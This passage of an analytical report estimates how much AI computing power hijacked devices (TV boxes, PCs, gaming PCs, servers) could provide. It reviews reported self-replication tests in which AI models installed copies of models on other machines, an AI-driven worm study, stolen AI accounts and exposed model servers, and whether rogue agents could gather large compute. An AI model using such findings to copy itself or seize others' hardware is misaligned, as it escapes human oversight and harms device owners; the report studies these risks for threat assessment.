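Even the total output of the 500 television boxes would be low. With a model that uses all its parameters for every token, each box could handle only 2.4 tokens a second, so the whole chain could produce no more than that. The mixture-of-experts version could reach about 43 tokens a second, but only with some 1,600 conversations running at once. If each box instead ran its own billion-parameter model at five tokens a second, the 500 boxes would produce about 2,500 tokens a second, roughly 60 times as many as the mixture-of-experts version, though the text would be much worse.

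Television boxes gain little from batching small models because their arithmetic speed already limits them, but an H100 gains a great deal. With batching, an H100 running at 40% of its rated speed could in principle produce almost 200,000 tokens a second with a billion-parameter model, as many as about 40,000 boxes. An RTX 4090 could also gain somewhat. Its arithmetic speed would allow about 1,100 tokens a second with a 30-billion-parameter model, compared with 67 for one user, but the 9 GB of memory left after loading the model limits how many conversations it can handle at once.

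Chen and colleagues designed BloomBee for work where total output matters more than delay, such as processing large sets of documents, writing reports or captioning photos.

### Large models on a single phone

Mixture-of-experts models also let one device run a model larger than its memory, because it can keep the experts it isn't using in storage. *Lever* (2026) reports that phones have about 10 GB of memory, which the model shares with the operating system and other apps. But reading a model from storage for every token can take up most of the generation time.

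*Millie 2* (Krause, 2026) largely overcame this problem for a version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 177 billion parameters that uses about 6.7 billion per token. Its compressed file is 56.3 GB, but it runs on an iPhone 18 Pro with 12 GB of memory. While the phone calculates one layer, the software predicts which experts the next layer will need and starts fetching them. It also favours experts already in memory.

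The phone produced 14.1 tokens a second at the start of a response and averaged 8.84 over 8,192 tokens. A smaller 36.9 GB version ran for an hour without external cooling at 8.06 tokens a second, and the battery fell from 75% to 40%. A phone could therefore run it for only two or three hours without charging.

Compression reduced the larger version's quality only slightly. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, the compressed model solved 78.4%, compared with 80.6% for the original. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests longer command-line tasks, it solved 68.5%, compared with 73.0%. Krause ran these tests on data-centre processors that imitated the phone's limits. In a smaller test on the phone itself, the compressed model completed 45 of 70 tasks on websites, while the original completed 43 on a server.

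Anthropic reported 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5, its best model in November 2025, so a model running on a phone is roughly a year behind the frontier on that test. The comparison probably overstates the phone model's ability, because scores near the top of an old benchmark don't separate strong models well, and developers may have trained newer models on similar problems. At eight tokens a second, the phone would also need more than three hours for a programming task that takes 100,000 tokens.

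Many computers could run the same model if they had enough fast storage. In Krause's tests, a MacBook Air reached 20 tokens a second using 6.8 GiB (7.3 GB) of memory. An ordinary PC that reads 50 GB a second could generate at most about 23 tokens a second, since each token requires reading roughly 2.1 GB, but a slow disk could reduce this sharply. Downloading the model would take 75 minutes at 100 Mbit/s.

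Television boxes are much less suitable. Many have only 8 or 16 GB of storage, and the arithmetic alone would take one about 1.4 seconds per token.

### What smaller models can do

Small models have improved quickly. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) examined more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. The size a model needed to average 35% on six tests, including mathematics, reasoning and following instructions, fell about tenfold in a year. Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in March 2025, so the data are older than the paper's date suggests. Puri also warns that developers may have tuned models to do well on these tests without making them more useful.

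The smallest models still contain much less knowledge than larger ones. Llama 3.2 1B, a 2024 model that could fit on a television box, scores 49.3% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, by Meta's figures. It outscores INTELLECT-1, which has ten times as many parameters, but falls well below Covenant-72B's 67.1%. Newer models of this size are probably better, but a billion parameters can store relatively few facts, and such models often fail at tasks with many steps.

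Models of 7 to 30 billion parameters, which fit on many gaming PCs, can do much more. Puri cites an experiment in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group, and as persuasive as many larger models. A larger model may be little better for writing short messages.

Puri also estimated that ten V100s, data-centre chips from 2017, would be enough for any of several harmful uses of models under 30 billion parameters, including disinformation, phishing and voice cloning. Together, the ten chips have about the same rated 16-bit speed as one H100, and Puri puts their price at a few thousand dollars. Small models are therefore a weak reason to expect AI botnets. They could run on hijacked devices, but most people using them for these purposes would need so little computation that they could buy it.

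### Work that divides among independent copies

Thousands of small models are most useful when a job consists of many short, separate tasks. Each device can translate, classify or summarize a different document, or answer a different person. If one disconnects, another can repeat its task. Most of the harmful uses that Puri studied also divide easily among devices.

Independent copies can also try the same problem many times. This helps when a program can check the answers, as with some mathematics and programming problems, because one correct attempt is enough. It helps much less when nobody can tell which answer is right, or when the model is too weak to find a correct one.

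Generating samples for reinforcement learning can be split across devices in the same way, as INTELLECT-2 showed, but the devices have to keep downloading new parameters. A 32-billion-parameter model at half a byte per parameter is 16 GB, which takes 21 minutes to download at 100 Mbit/s. Sending one update to 10,000 devices would transfer 160,000 GB. A billion-parameter model would take only 40 seconds per device, so television boxes could keep up with the updates, but their samples would only help train a very small model.

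Long tasks are hard to divide among devices. An AI agent that fixes a large program has to read the result of each step before choosing the next, so a thousand devices can't finish one program a thousand times faster, though each could work on a different program. On a television box, a 100,000-token task would take nearly six hours even with a billion-parameter model, longer than the average SETI@home computer stayed available. Unless the device saved its progress, another would have to start the task again.

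## Reported cases of AI run on captured machines

No botnet has been publicly confirmed to have trained an AI model or run a language model on hijacked household devices. Researchers have shown in the laboratory that cheap devices can run a model together, very slowly, and one criminal has advertised a botnet for AI work without proving that it exists. Most confirmed misuse of other people's AI computing involves either stolen accounts with AI providers or model servers that their owners left open to the internet.

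### A design and an advertisement

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, *AIBot* (Zhao, Shu and colleagues, 2022) proposed a botnet that would spread AI calculations over its devices. A design is the weakest kind of evidence, because it doesn't show that anyone has such a botnet or could gather enough suitable machines. A botnet would also have had less to run at the time, because leading open-weight models such as BLOOM were far too large for a single PC.

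In July 2026 Flare, a company that monitors criminal forums, reported an advertisement for a botnet called the Mycelium Framework. Morag (2026), in *Mycelium Framework*, calls it the first botnet Flare has seen advertised as an AI service. The seller claims that the software checks what each hijacked machine has, including its processor, graphics card, AI models and AI accounts, and assigns work to match.

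In Morag's description of how this could work, machines with access to a paid AI account would get the most demanding tasks. Machines that already run an open-weight model would get bulk jobs, such as summarizing and classifying text. Those with only an ordinary processor would prepare data or pass tasks along.

Flare couldn't confirm that any of the botnet's advertised features work. The seller provided no source code or demonstration, and Flare found nothing more about the botnet in other underground sources. Morag thinks many parts of the 1,700-word post look wildly exaggerated, but still considers every feature technically feasible, since earlier malware has had most of them. Morag reports no machine counts, speeds or model sizes from which to estimate capacity, and a botnet with all the advertised features could still have only a handful of machines able to run a useful model.

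The seller's division of work is at least realistic. Each AI task goes to one machine or account that can handle it alone, so nobody has to split a model across the internet as Petals does. But nearly all the AI capacity would then come from machines with good graphics cards and from stolen accounts, and adding a million television boxes would hardly increase it.

### Fifteen television boxes running one model

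Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of AI, bought 15 Android television boxes and ran one model across them to measure what they could do together (Zhou and Freeman, 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). Each box had 4 GB of memory and held part of Gemma 4 26B-A4B (林, 2026, *Anthropic測AI跨裝置複製，電視盒與雲端實驗各做到哪一步？*). This open-weight Google model has 26 billion parameters and uses about four billion of them for each token.

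The boxes produced about 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 300-token answer would take 13 minutes and a 100,000-token programming task about three days.

Arithmetic probably explains only part of the delay. A model with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, which a box with the common RK3328 chip could do in 0.8 seconds at 20% of its rated speed. The remaining time may have been spent exchanging data, or the processors may have run below 20% of their rated speed.

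If the boxes were in 15 different homes and worked one after another, with 50 milliseconds between each box and the next, the extra delay would be about 0.75 seconds per token, and output would fall to roughly 0.3 tokens a second. That loss is fairly small because the boxes are already so slow.

At half a byte per parameter, the same model takes up 13 GB, which fits in the memory of an ordinary PC with 32 GB. If the PC reads 50 GB a second, it could generate up to 25 tokens a second, more than 60 times as many as the 15 boxes. Pooling the boxes' memory is therefore useful only to someone who has many boxes and no PCs.

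A single television box would have to run a much smaller model. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes a test of Gemma 3 1B on a cheap single-board computer with 4 GB of memory that controls part of a house. Compressed to 4 bits, the model's file was 768 MB, about 50% larger than the rule of half a byte per parameter predicts. A box with 1 GB of memory would therefore struggle to run it.

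In a single informal test, Saxton gave the model three rules and a list of three devices it could control. The model followed the rules and correctly turned "about a third" into 33, but then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist.

Zhou and Freeman also tested whether an AI could set up models on new devices without human help. GLM-5.2, a much larger model running on a separate server, got Llama 3.1 8B working on all eight emulated Android devices in four of five trials. Saxton notes that the researchers call these results an upper bound, because the test conditions were easy.

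The trials are even weaker evidence of the capacity of real television boxes. The eight devices were simulated in the cloud, and Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 4 GB at half a byte per parameter, which is all the memory of a well-equipped box. The model that directed the set-up also ran elsewhere. 林 reports that when three smaller models tried to direct it, including the Gemma model that had run on the 15 boxes, none got a model server working. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

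One of their results is that a 9-billion-parameter model got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware. If an AI can work out the right set-up for each device, incompatible software would rule out fewer devices in a botnet of mixed hardware, though the devices' memory and speed would stay the same.

### Tests in which some machines had powerful chips

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues tested a different arrangement, in which a few powerful machines run the AI model for many weak ones. They built a worm (malware that copies itself from machine to machine) that uses an open-weight language model to make its decisions, and ran it in a sealed virtual network of 33 machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices.

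The model needed one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, and the researchers designated five of the 33 machines as having one. The other 28 sent their questions to those five and received text back. This works over slow connections and even on a router with almost no memory, but such a router adds no AI computation.

The main runs used a shared pool of graphics processors, so they don't show whether five separate machines, each also running its owner's work on its own chip, could have kept up with the requests. In a separate test, the worm set up the model on machines with graphics processors in 22 of 32 attempts, or about 69%. At that success rate, counting every machine with the right chip would overstate the number of usable machines by about 45%.

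Guan and colleagues conclude that self-sustaining AI-driven threats are "no longer theoretical", and their tests support this for a network that contains data-centre chips. Few gaming PCs have even 24 GB of video memory, so a network in which 15% of the machines could run this model is far from typical. A smaller or more compressed model would fit on more machines but might make worse decisions.

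In May 2026, the research group Palisade tested whether AI models could put a working copy of a model on another machine. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the success rate of Anthropic's models at the whole task rose from 6% to 81% within a year. Here too, the target machines had good hardware, with graphics processors able to run the model, according to Live in the Future. Zhou and Freeman set out to show that expensive chips aren't strictly necessary, but they still call data-centre processors "a clear, high-value target".

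### What operators do with household devices

Operators of household botnets mostly sell the devices' internet connections. *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* (Zorz, November 2026) describes another such network. The XCPE boxes also carried out advertising fraud.

AI companies' demand for data may already contribute to this trade. Krebs on Security lists mass scraping of web content for AI projects among the main kinds of unwanted traffic that pass through residential proxies. Scrapers may therefore be using a hijacked television box's internet address to collect AI training data, while the box's processor does almost none of the work.

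State-linked hackers also seem to want hijacked devices for tasks that need little arithmetic. An advisory from IC3, the FBI's internet-crime centre, describes how hackers linked to China use networks of hijacked devices to browse the internet anonymously. *JDY Botnet Evolves After KV Takedown, Targets Military Networks* (Paganini, 2026) reports on a smaller network of more than 1,500 routers and other devices that searches the internet for exposed services.

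GreedyRat, a botnet that XLab described at the end of November, comes closer to selling computation. ThreatRoundup's *GreedyRat Turns Cheap Android TV Boxes Into a Bandwidth Black Market* (2026) reports that the botnet's operators put six to eight programs for selling bandwidth on each Android TV box. They also run virtual phones on the boxes, using some of the processor and memory, and rent these phones out for fraud. One of the operators' accounts showed more than 450,000 active devices on September 28, and XLab collected hardware identifiers for 660,000.

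XLab estimates that GreedyRat may earn about $70,000 a month, or 11 to 16 cents per box. This gives a rough way to compare the value of a box's connection with the value of its processor. An H100 can produce as much text with a billion-parameter model as about 40,000 boxes, so 660,000 boxes would do the work of 16 or 17 H100s. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, renting that many would cost about $36,000 a month:

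660,000 ÷ 40,000 × $3 × 730 hours ≈ $36,000

On these assumptions, AI work would bring in about half as much as GreedyRat's present business. The comparison favors AI because it assumes every box runs the model all the time and customers would pay full price for text from a very small model. If an H100 rented for $6 an hour, AI work would bring in about as much as the present business. An operator could also try to do both, since generating text uses little bandwidth, but a box that already runs half a dozen other programs may not have 768 MB of memory to spare.

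Investigators could have missed some AI use, because a device running a model by itself sends very little traffic, while attacks and proxy traffic reach other companies' networks, where somebody may measure them. But researchers also analyze botnet software, as XLab did with Kimwolf, and a model file of hundreds of megabytes would be hard to overlook. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence against AI work on the large television-box botnets that researchers have studied closely. It is weaker evidence about hijacked servers and office PCs, where a language model would stand out less.

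### Stolen accounts and open model servers

An intruder can run much more AI through a stolen cloud account than on a hijacked television box. The security company Sysdig named this kind of theft LLMjacking in May 2024, after it found attackers using stolen cloud credentials to reach language models hosted by several providers. Sysdig calculated that such an attack could cost the account's owner more than $46,000 a day.

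At $3 an hour for each chip, $46,000 would rent about 640 H100s for a day. Their combined rated speed is higher than that of ten million television boxes. The comparison is loose, because $46,000 is a worst case based on the account's limits, and the price of a hosted model includes the provider's other costs and profit. Still, one account could plausibly give an intruder hundreds of times as much AI computation as a thousand hijacked gaming PCs, if only a few of those PCs were online with a suitable card. The models would also be far better.

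Some thieves resell this access. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that it accused of using stolen keys to sell access to its Azure OpenAI service. Morag reports that theft of AI computing is becoming more common, but gives no counts.

Exposed model servers are another source of computation. Many people run open-weight models with Ollama, a free program that other software can send requests to, and some leave it reachable from the internet. Cisco's Talos research group found 1,139 such servers in 2025, of which 214 had a model ready to use. In a much larger search published in January 2026, SentinelOne and Censys found about 175,000 servers in 130 countries over 293 days.

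The larger figure has the same weakness as a botnet count taken over many months. About 23,000 of the servers accounted for most of the sightings, and the rest appeared less often. If each of those 23,000 were as fast as an RTX 4060, their combined rated speed would equal that of about 700 H100s. Many probably have no graphics card, so the true total could be much lower. But their owners have already installed a model on machines that can run it, so these servers have enough memory, unlike most devices in a botnet.

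These are counts of servers that strangers could use, and strangers will have used only some of them. Pillar Security recorded about 35,000 attack sessions against decoy AI servers in December 2025 and January 2026, and linked some of the activity to a service that resells access. A session can be a brief check that a server responds, so the number of sessions can't be converted into an amount of computation.

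The reported use of hijacked accounts and servers also fits how security companies now describe botnet operators. Trend Micro's *The Industrialization of Botnets* distinguishes between operators who collect bandwidth, those who want a foothold in particular organizations, and those who steal cloud credentials. Cloud credentials can give access to data-centre chips, so the operators who steal them are the most likely to gain substantial computing power, even if they hold far fewer machines.

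Having a botnet doesn't seem to make its operator want to run AI on it. Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used AI for most of the work of running a live botnet. Trend Micro analysed more than 200 of his session logs from Gemini CLI, a program that sends requests to models on Google's servers.

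## Estimates for four kinds of botnet

On middle estimates, 500 hijacked servers with eight AI chips each would have about eight times the available computing power of ten million television boxes. A million ordinary PCs would roughly match the boxes, and 50,000 gaming PCs with good graphics cards would have three or four times as much as either. Only the servers could run the largest open-weight models at a useful speed, or train a model with tens of billions of parameters without splitting it between machines.

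All four botnets would supply far less computation than a frontier data centre. Colossus 2 could do 100 days of the servers' work in a little over three hours, and 100 days of the boxes' work in 16 minutes.

### Inputs

Each estimate is the number of devices multiplied by the share available at once, the peak speed of each device and the share of that peak it achieves. Each cell in the table below gives a low, a middle and a high value. M marks a figure that was measured or derived from published specifications, and A marks an assumption. The device counts are also assumptions, although ten million boxes is about what Google counted in BADBOX 2.0.

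| Input | Ten million television boxes | One million ordinary PCs | 50,000 gaming PCs | 500 AI servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share available at once | 27% (M), 50% (A), 80% (A) | 15% (A), 27% (M), 60% (M) | 15% (A), 27% (M), 60% (M) | 10% (A), 50% (A), 90% (A) |
| Peak speed per device, trillion FLOP/s | 0.048 (M), 0.048 (M), 0.096 (A) | 0.3 (A), 0.8 (M), 1.2 (A) | 25 (M), 62 (M), 88 (M) | 2,500 (M), 7,900 (M), 18,000 (M) |
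| Share of peak achieved | 10% (A), 20% (A), 40% (A) | 10% (A), 20% (A), 40% (A) | 10% (A), 22% (M), 40% (M) | 20% (A), 30% (A), 40% (M) |
| Free memory per device, GB | 0.5 (A), 1 (A), 2 (A) | 4 (A), 8 (A), 12 (A) | 8 (A), 12 (M), 12 (M) | 640 (M), 640 (M), 1,440 (M) |

Even the measured figures come from other machines, so applying them here is partly guesswork. The 27% is the share of Torpig's computers that were online in a typical hour of 2009. The 60% is what SETI@home got from its volunteers' PCs, and few hijacked PCs would match that.

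The 22% for gaming PCs comes from Pluralis-8B, the open training run that used single graphics cards. Avraham and colleagues report that the network peaked at 171,500 tokens a second, or 4.31 tokens for every trillion operations the machines were rated to perform. Training a model with 8.6 billion parameters takes about 52 billion operations per token, so the machines ran at about 22% of their rated speed, counting the time they spent waiting for one another. Most of them were better than an ordinary gaming PC and had faster connections.

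The speeds for gaming PCs are those of an RTX 3060, an RTX 5070 and an RTX 5070 Ti. According to TweakTown's *Half of all PC gamers now have GPUs with more than 8GB* (2026), 43% of the computers in a spring edition of Valve's survey had 12, 16, or at least 24 GB of video memory. The total was 40% in November, so it changed much less than the shares for individual sizes. Integrated graphics probably make both totals too high.

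Sales figures suggested that about 5% of all PCs have a graphics card with at least 12 GB of memory. A million average PCs would contain about 50,000 such cards, so the two PC estimates could describe the processors and the graphics cards of the same botnet. But infected PCs are often old, so a real botnet of a million PCs would probably have fewer such cards.

The three speeds for the servers are those of eight A100s, eight H100s and eight B200s. Guan and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.76 million data-centre GPUs shipped in 2023, and conclude that most of those sold over the past four years are from the H100's generation or newer. The 4,000 chips in this case are about 0.1% of the 2023 shipments. No botnet in the reported cases is known to have held that many. The chips' owners bought them to use, so the share available to a botnet is a wide guess.

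### Results

The middle estimate for the boxes works out as follows:

10 million × 50% × 48 billion FLOP/s × 20% × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 4 × 10^23 FLOP

Half the boxes running at 20% of peak do the same work as all of them running at 10%. This figure does not account for insufficient memory or time spent waiting for data.

In the table, H100-equivalents measure the combined rated speed of the devices available at once, so they can be compared with the published sizes of data centres. The last column gives output for a model that fits on one device or, for the servers, on a group of two or three.

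| Botnet | Estimate | H100-equivalents | FLOP over 100 days | Largest model it could train | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten million television boxes | Low | 130 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 30 million parameters | 58 billion tokens a day, Gemma 3 1B |
| | Middle | 240 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 60 million | 650 billion |
| | High | 780 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 125 million | 3,100 billion |
| One million ordinary PCs | Low | 45 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 250 million | 13 billion tokens a day, Qwen3-8B |
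| | Middle | 220 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 500 million | 87 billion |
| | High | 730 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 750 million | 390 billion |
| 50,000 gaming PCs | Low | 190 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 500 million | 75 billion tokens a day, Qwen3-8B |
| | Middle | 850 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 750 million | 2,100 billion |
| | High | 2,700 | 9.1 × 10^24 | 8 billion, if split between PCs | 7,500 billion |
| 500 AI servers | Low | 130 | 2.2 × 10^23 | 30 billion | 16 copies of Kimi K3 |
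| | Middle | 2,000 | 5.1 × 10^24 | 40 billion | 83 copies |
| | High | 8,200 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 90 billion | 225 copies |

### Training

A device can take part only if it has enough memory for its copy of the model, at 16 bytes per parameter, no matter how many other devices there are. In the three household botnets, memory limits the model's size long before computing power does.

The boxes are the extreme case. Their middle estimate of 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP over 100 days is nearly as much as was used to train Covenant-72B, but a box with 1 GB free can train a model of only about 60 million parameters. Training a model that small takes about a millionth of the botnet's total. If the training text were split among all five million available boxes, each would get 240 tokens, less than a page. The operator would do better to use a few hundred boxes, and could use the rest only to train other tiny models.

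An ordinary PC with 8 GB of free memory could train a model with 500 million parameters, but slowly. Suppose each PC processes 16,000 tokens per step and sends an update after each round of 50 steps. At 20% of the PC's rated speed, a round would take a little over four hours, plus about eight minutes to upload the update at 16 Mbit/s. A hundred PCs could process the ten billion tokens that such a model needs in about three weeks if they all stayed on, but interruptions would make many of them lose or delay a round. A thousand PCs would use up the same tokens in about 12 rounds, which is probably too few for the copies to learn much from one another.

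Gaming PCs are faster, but their 12 GB of memory raises the limit on model size only to 750 million parameters. A single RTX 5070 running non-stop at 30% of its rated speed could train a model of that size in about six weeks. Using the other 49,999 PCs could shorten the training time but couldn't make the model any larger.

Splitting the model between machines avoids this problem, and the high estimate for gaming PCs assumes that it works. The figure of 8 billion parameters comes from Pluralis-8B, which used only about a fiftieth of the total computation in the middle estimate for this botnet. But nobody has published a comparable run on 12 GB cards with household upload speeds.

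The servers come closest to using all their computing power. By Epoch AI's rough rule for extra replicas, training with 250 copies of a model would take about three times as much computation as training with one, which leaves the equivalent of 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That would suit a model of about 120 billion parameters, but a server with eight H100s can hold only 40 billion parameters during training. The operator could use the extra computation to train on more text, up to about seven trillion tokens. Sending an update at 8 bits per parameter would take a little over five minutes at 1,000 Mbit/s, which is tolerable if the servers exchange updates only once or twice an hour.

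The low estimate is 50 servers with eight A100s each, and arithmetic becomes the limit instead. After the penalty for 50 replicas, those servers could train a model with about 30 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) likewise finds that losses grow with the number of sites and that the memory at each site limits the size of the model.

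### Running models

Small models suit all four botnets much better than large ones, because each device can work alone. The estimate for boxes uses Gemma 3 1B, whose 768 MB compressed file leaves too little room on a box with 1 GB of memory. The share of boxes that can run the model is assumed to be 25%, 50% or 90%.

Their speed is less uncertain. *An Evaluation of LLMs Inference on Popular Single-board Computers* (2025) found that models with a billion or more parameters were difficult to run reliably on a Raspberry Pi 4 and typically produced fewer than five tokens a second. The Pi has a better processor than most television boxes, so the estimates use one, three and five tokens a second. Models with at most 135 million parameters ran at more than 15 tokens a second on the same board, but they can do little beyond parsing simple commands or sorting short texts.

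At the middle estimate, the boxes would produce about 650 billion tokens a day, enough for two billion 300-token answers. With batching, the same work would take only about 38 H100s.

For PCs, the estimates use Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model that takes up 4 GB at half a byte per parameter. They assume that between 50% and 95% of the PCs have enough memory to run it. The speeds, two to eight tokens a second per PC, are scaled to this smaller model from the earlier tests of a 27-billion-parameter model on a 2018 laptop and a 2022 desktop.

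Graphics cards run the same model much faster. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tested three recent gaming cards with 64 requests at once. An RTX 5060 Ti produced 1,798 tokens a second, an RTX 5070 Ti 2,899 and an RTX 5090 4,678. The middle estimate for 50,000 gaming PCs uses the slowest of these speeds and comes to 2.1 trillion tokens a day, about 24 times the output of a million ordinary PCs.

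A data centre would need about 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit speed to match that output, or about 500 if they used 8-bit numbers. That is close to the gaming PCs' rated total of 850 H100-equivalents, so the PCs would lose very little by being scattered on this kind of work. Adding a second RTX 5090 to the same computer lowered output slightly, to 4,466 tokens a second, which is further evidence that small models run best as separate copies.

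Speed depends heavily on the type of work. When the requests included about 8,000 tokens of documents to read, the RTX 5060 Ti generated only 115 tokens a second and took almost ten seconds to begin its answer. The low estimate uses this speed. Serving one person at a time is even slower. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) measured 57 tokens a second for a 7-billion-parameter model on an RTX 4060 Ti. That card's temperature levelled off at 57 to 65 °C and heat never slowed it down, so a well-cooled gaming PC could probably keep up its speed for as long as it stayed available.

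### What the largest open model would need

The servers' results are for a much larger model, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. SemiAnalysis lists its weights as 4-bit, so they take up at least 1,400 GB. A server with eight H100s doesn't have enough memory to hold them, but three such servers together do. A server with eight B200s has 1,440 GB, which leaves almost no room for the text being processed, so the high estimate uses two of those servers per copy of the model.

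The next table shows what one copy would need on the other botnets, with a delay of 50 milliseconds between each device and the next.

| Devices | Free memory each | Devices per copy | Time per token | Time for a 300-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television boxes | 1 GB | 1,400 | 92 seconds | Nearly 8 hours |
| Ordinary PCs | 8 GB | 175 | 10 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Gaming PCs | 12 GB | 117 | 6 seconds | 30 minutes |
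| Servers with eight H100s | 640 GB | 3 | 0.15 seconds | Under a minute |

These times are optimistic because they assume that the conversation takes up no memory and that no device drops out. The three servers could also handle many conversations at once. If each server sends the next about 16 KB per token, a 1,000 Mbit/s connection could carry about 7,600 tokens a second, so 83 copies of the model could together process at most about 55 billion tokens a day.

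When the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, Willison reported that it had scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. If it is about the same size as Kimi K3, whoever controlled the 500 servers could run a model only a few months behind the best public ones. Television boxes could not run such a model at a usable speed, no matter how many were hijacked.

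### How the totals compare with data centres

The middle estimate for the servers is 2,000 H100-equivalents, about 1/740 of Colossus 2 and 0.005% of the world's AI computing power. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading developers in a comparison by Epoch AI, was using about 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), but that is still about 50 times the middle estimate for the servers. The high estimate for the servers is 8,200, close to the 7,800 that Epoch AI estimated for a single CoreWeave site in Denton, Texas, in May 2025.

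The gap is just as large for training totals. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows four- to sixfold a year, which would put the largest runs of late 2026 at about 3.5 × 10^27 to 6 × 10^27 FLOP. On the middle estimates, a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP would use about 1,000 times as much computation as the servers could supply in 100 days, 3,000 times as much as the gaming PCs could, and more than 12,000 times as much as either the boxes or the ordinary PCs could.

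In the table, only the high estimate for servers reaches the computation used to train GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That estimate doesn't include the efficiency lost by using 450 replicas, which would cut the useful amount to less than half of GPT-4's. Developing a model also takes computation beyond the final training run. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, so a botnet that could match one run would still lack the computing power to work out how to do it well. An operator could avoid some of those experiments by copying published methods.

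The servers would be more useful for inference. At OpenAI's ratio of one H100-equivalent per thousand users, 2,000 H100-equivalents would serve about two million people. The ratio doesn't apply to the gaming PCs, which can't hold the kind of models OpenAI offers.

### Which inputs matter most

The table below shows how many times larger the FLOP total becomes when one input moves from its low to its high value.

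| Botnet | Share available | Peak speed | Share of peak achieved | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television boxes | 3 | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| Ordinary PCs | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| Gaming PCs | 4 | 3.5 | 4 | 56 |
| Servers | 9 | 7 | 2 | 130 |

The most important unknown for the servers is how much of the time their owners leave the chips idle. The type of chip matters almost as much. The inputs are unlikely to all be at their lowest or highest at once. If they vary independently, the high end of a more realistic range is about 20 times the low end.

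If the number of boxes is fixed at ten million, the estimate depends most on the share of peak speed. But the number of boxes is the least certain input. Google's figure for BADBOX 2.0 is ten times HUMAN's, and starting from one million boxes would cut the middle estimate to 24 H100-equivalents, or three servers.

The estimate for ordinary PCs is equally sensitive to all three inputs, but including their graphics cards would affect it more. Adding 50,000 cards with at least 12 GB of memory would raise the middle estimate from 220 H100-equivalents to more than 1,000, so a twentieth of the machines would supply about 80% of the total.

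Other inputs matter more for particular tasks. In the household botnets, the size of the largest trainable model depends almost entirely on free memory. The type of request affects the gaming PCs' text output more than any other input. The fastest estimated speed is 25 times the slowest, mainly because of the difference between short questions and long documents.

### Can rogue agents reach 10,000 H100-equivalents?

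Rogue AI agents are AI systems that run and copy themselves outside anyone's control. In November 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said it saw no decisive barrier to such agents reaching a large scale. Its researchers disagreed about whether the agents could reach 10,000 H100-equivalents, a total that would include hardware of every kind, not just hijacked devices.

The best argument for METR's view is how much hardware now exists. Ten thousand H100-equivalents were about 0.2% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2024 and are about 0.025% today. Agents also don't need to work together on one calculation, so they avoid most of the losses that make distributed training so inefficient. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a capable open-weight model, runs on two H100s. Ten thousand H100s could therefore run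 5,000 copies, each handling many tasks at once.

None of the 12 estimates in the table reaches 10,000, though the high estimate for servers comes close. Reaching 10,000 with middle availability would take about 2,500 servers with eight H100s each, 590,000 gaming PCs with an RTX 5070, 46 million ordinary PCs or more than 400 million television boxes. The largest reported botnet has 17 million devices. A botnet of 12 million average PCs might contain enough good graphics cards, but each card could run only a model that fits in 12 GB.

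Household devices therefore do little to settle METR's disagreement, which depends on data-centre chips. The estimates fit METR's more general claim, because they show no sharp limit on how many small agents could run at once. They give much less support to the idea that rogue agents could train a better successor on hijacked hardware.

### Would gaming PCs make a useful AI botnet?

Some security researchers list botnets of gaming PCs as a possible source of computation for autonomous hacking agents, by analogy with cryptocurrency mining. They expect mixed hardware and slow, inconsistent output to be problems, and note that work on AI botnets has so far been only theoretical.

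Running small models is like cryptocurrency mining in that both jobs divide into independent pieces, so 50,000 gaming PCs would come close to their full rated speed on short requests. Mixed hardware matters little when each card processes its own requests, since a slow card just processes fewer. Problems would probably arise in training or in running models too big for one card.

Qwen3.6-27B, which *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* lists as running on a single A100, takes up 13.5 GB at half a byte per parameter, slightly over the 12 GB cutoff. An agent also has to keep a long record of its task in memory, which leaves less space for the model. Until somebody measures agents on ordinary gaming PCs, with owners using them and switching them off, the middle estimate of 2.1 trillion tokens a day is best read as a high estimate for agent work. The test with long documents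 suggests the real figure could be ten or twenty times lower.

### Could a frontier agent run on personal computers?

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about rapid AI progress, includes a powerful model called Agent-2. In *Most Questionable Details in AI 2027*, a discussion of the scenario, one commenter is sure that Agent-2 couldn't run on personal computers. The fictional company that built it has about 15% of the world's AI computing power and could run around a million copies, so the commenter reasons that a server would need roughly one ten-millionth of the world's AI chips to hold one copy.

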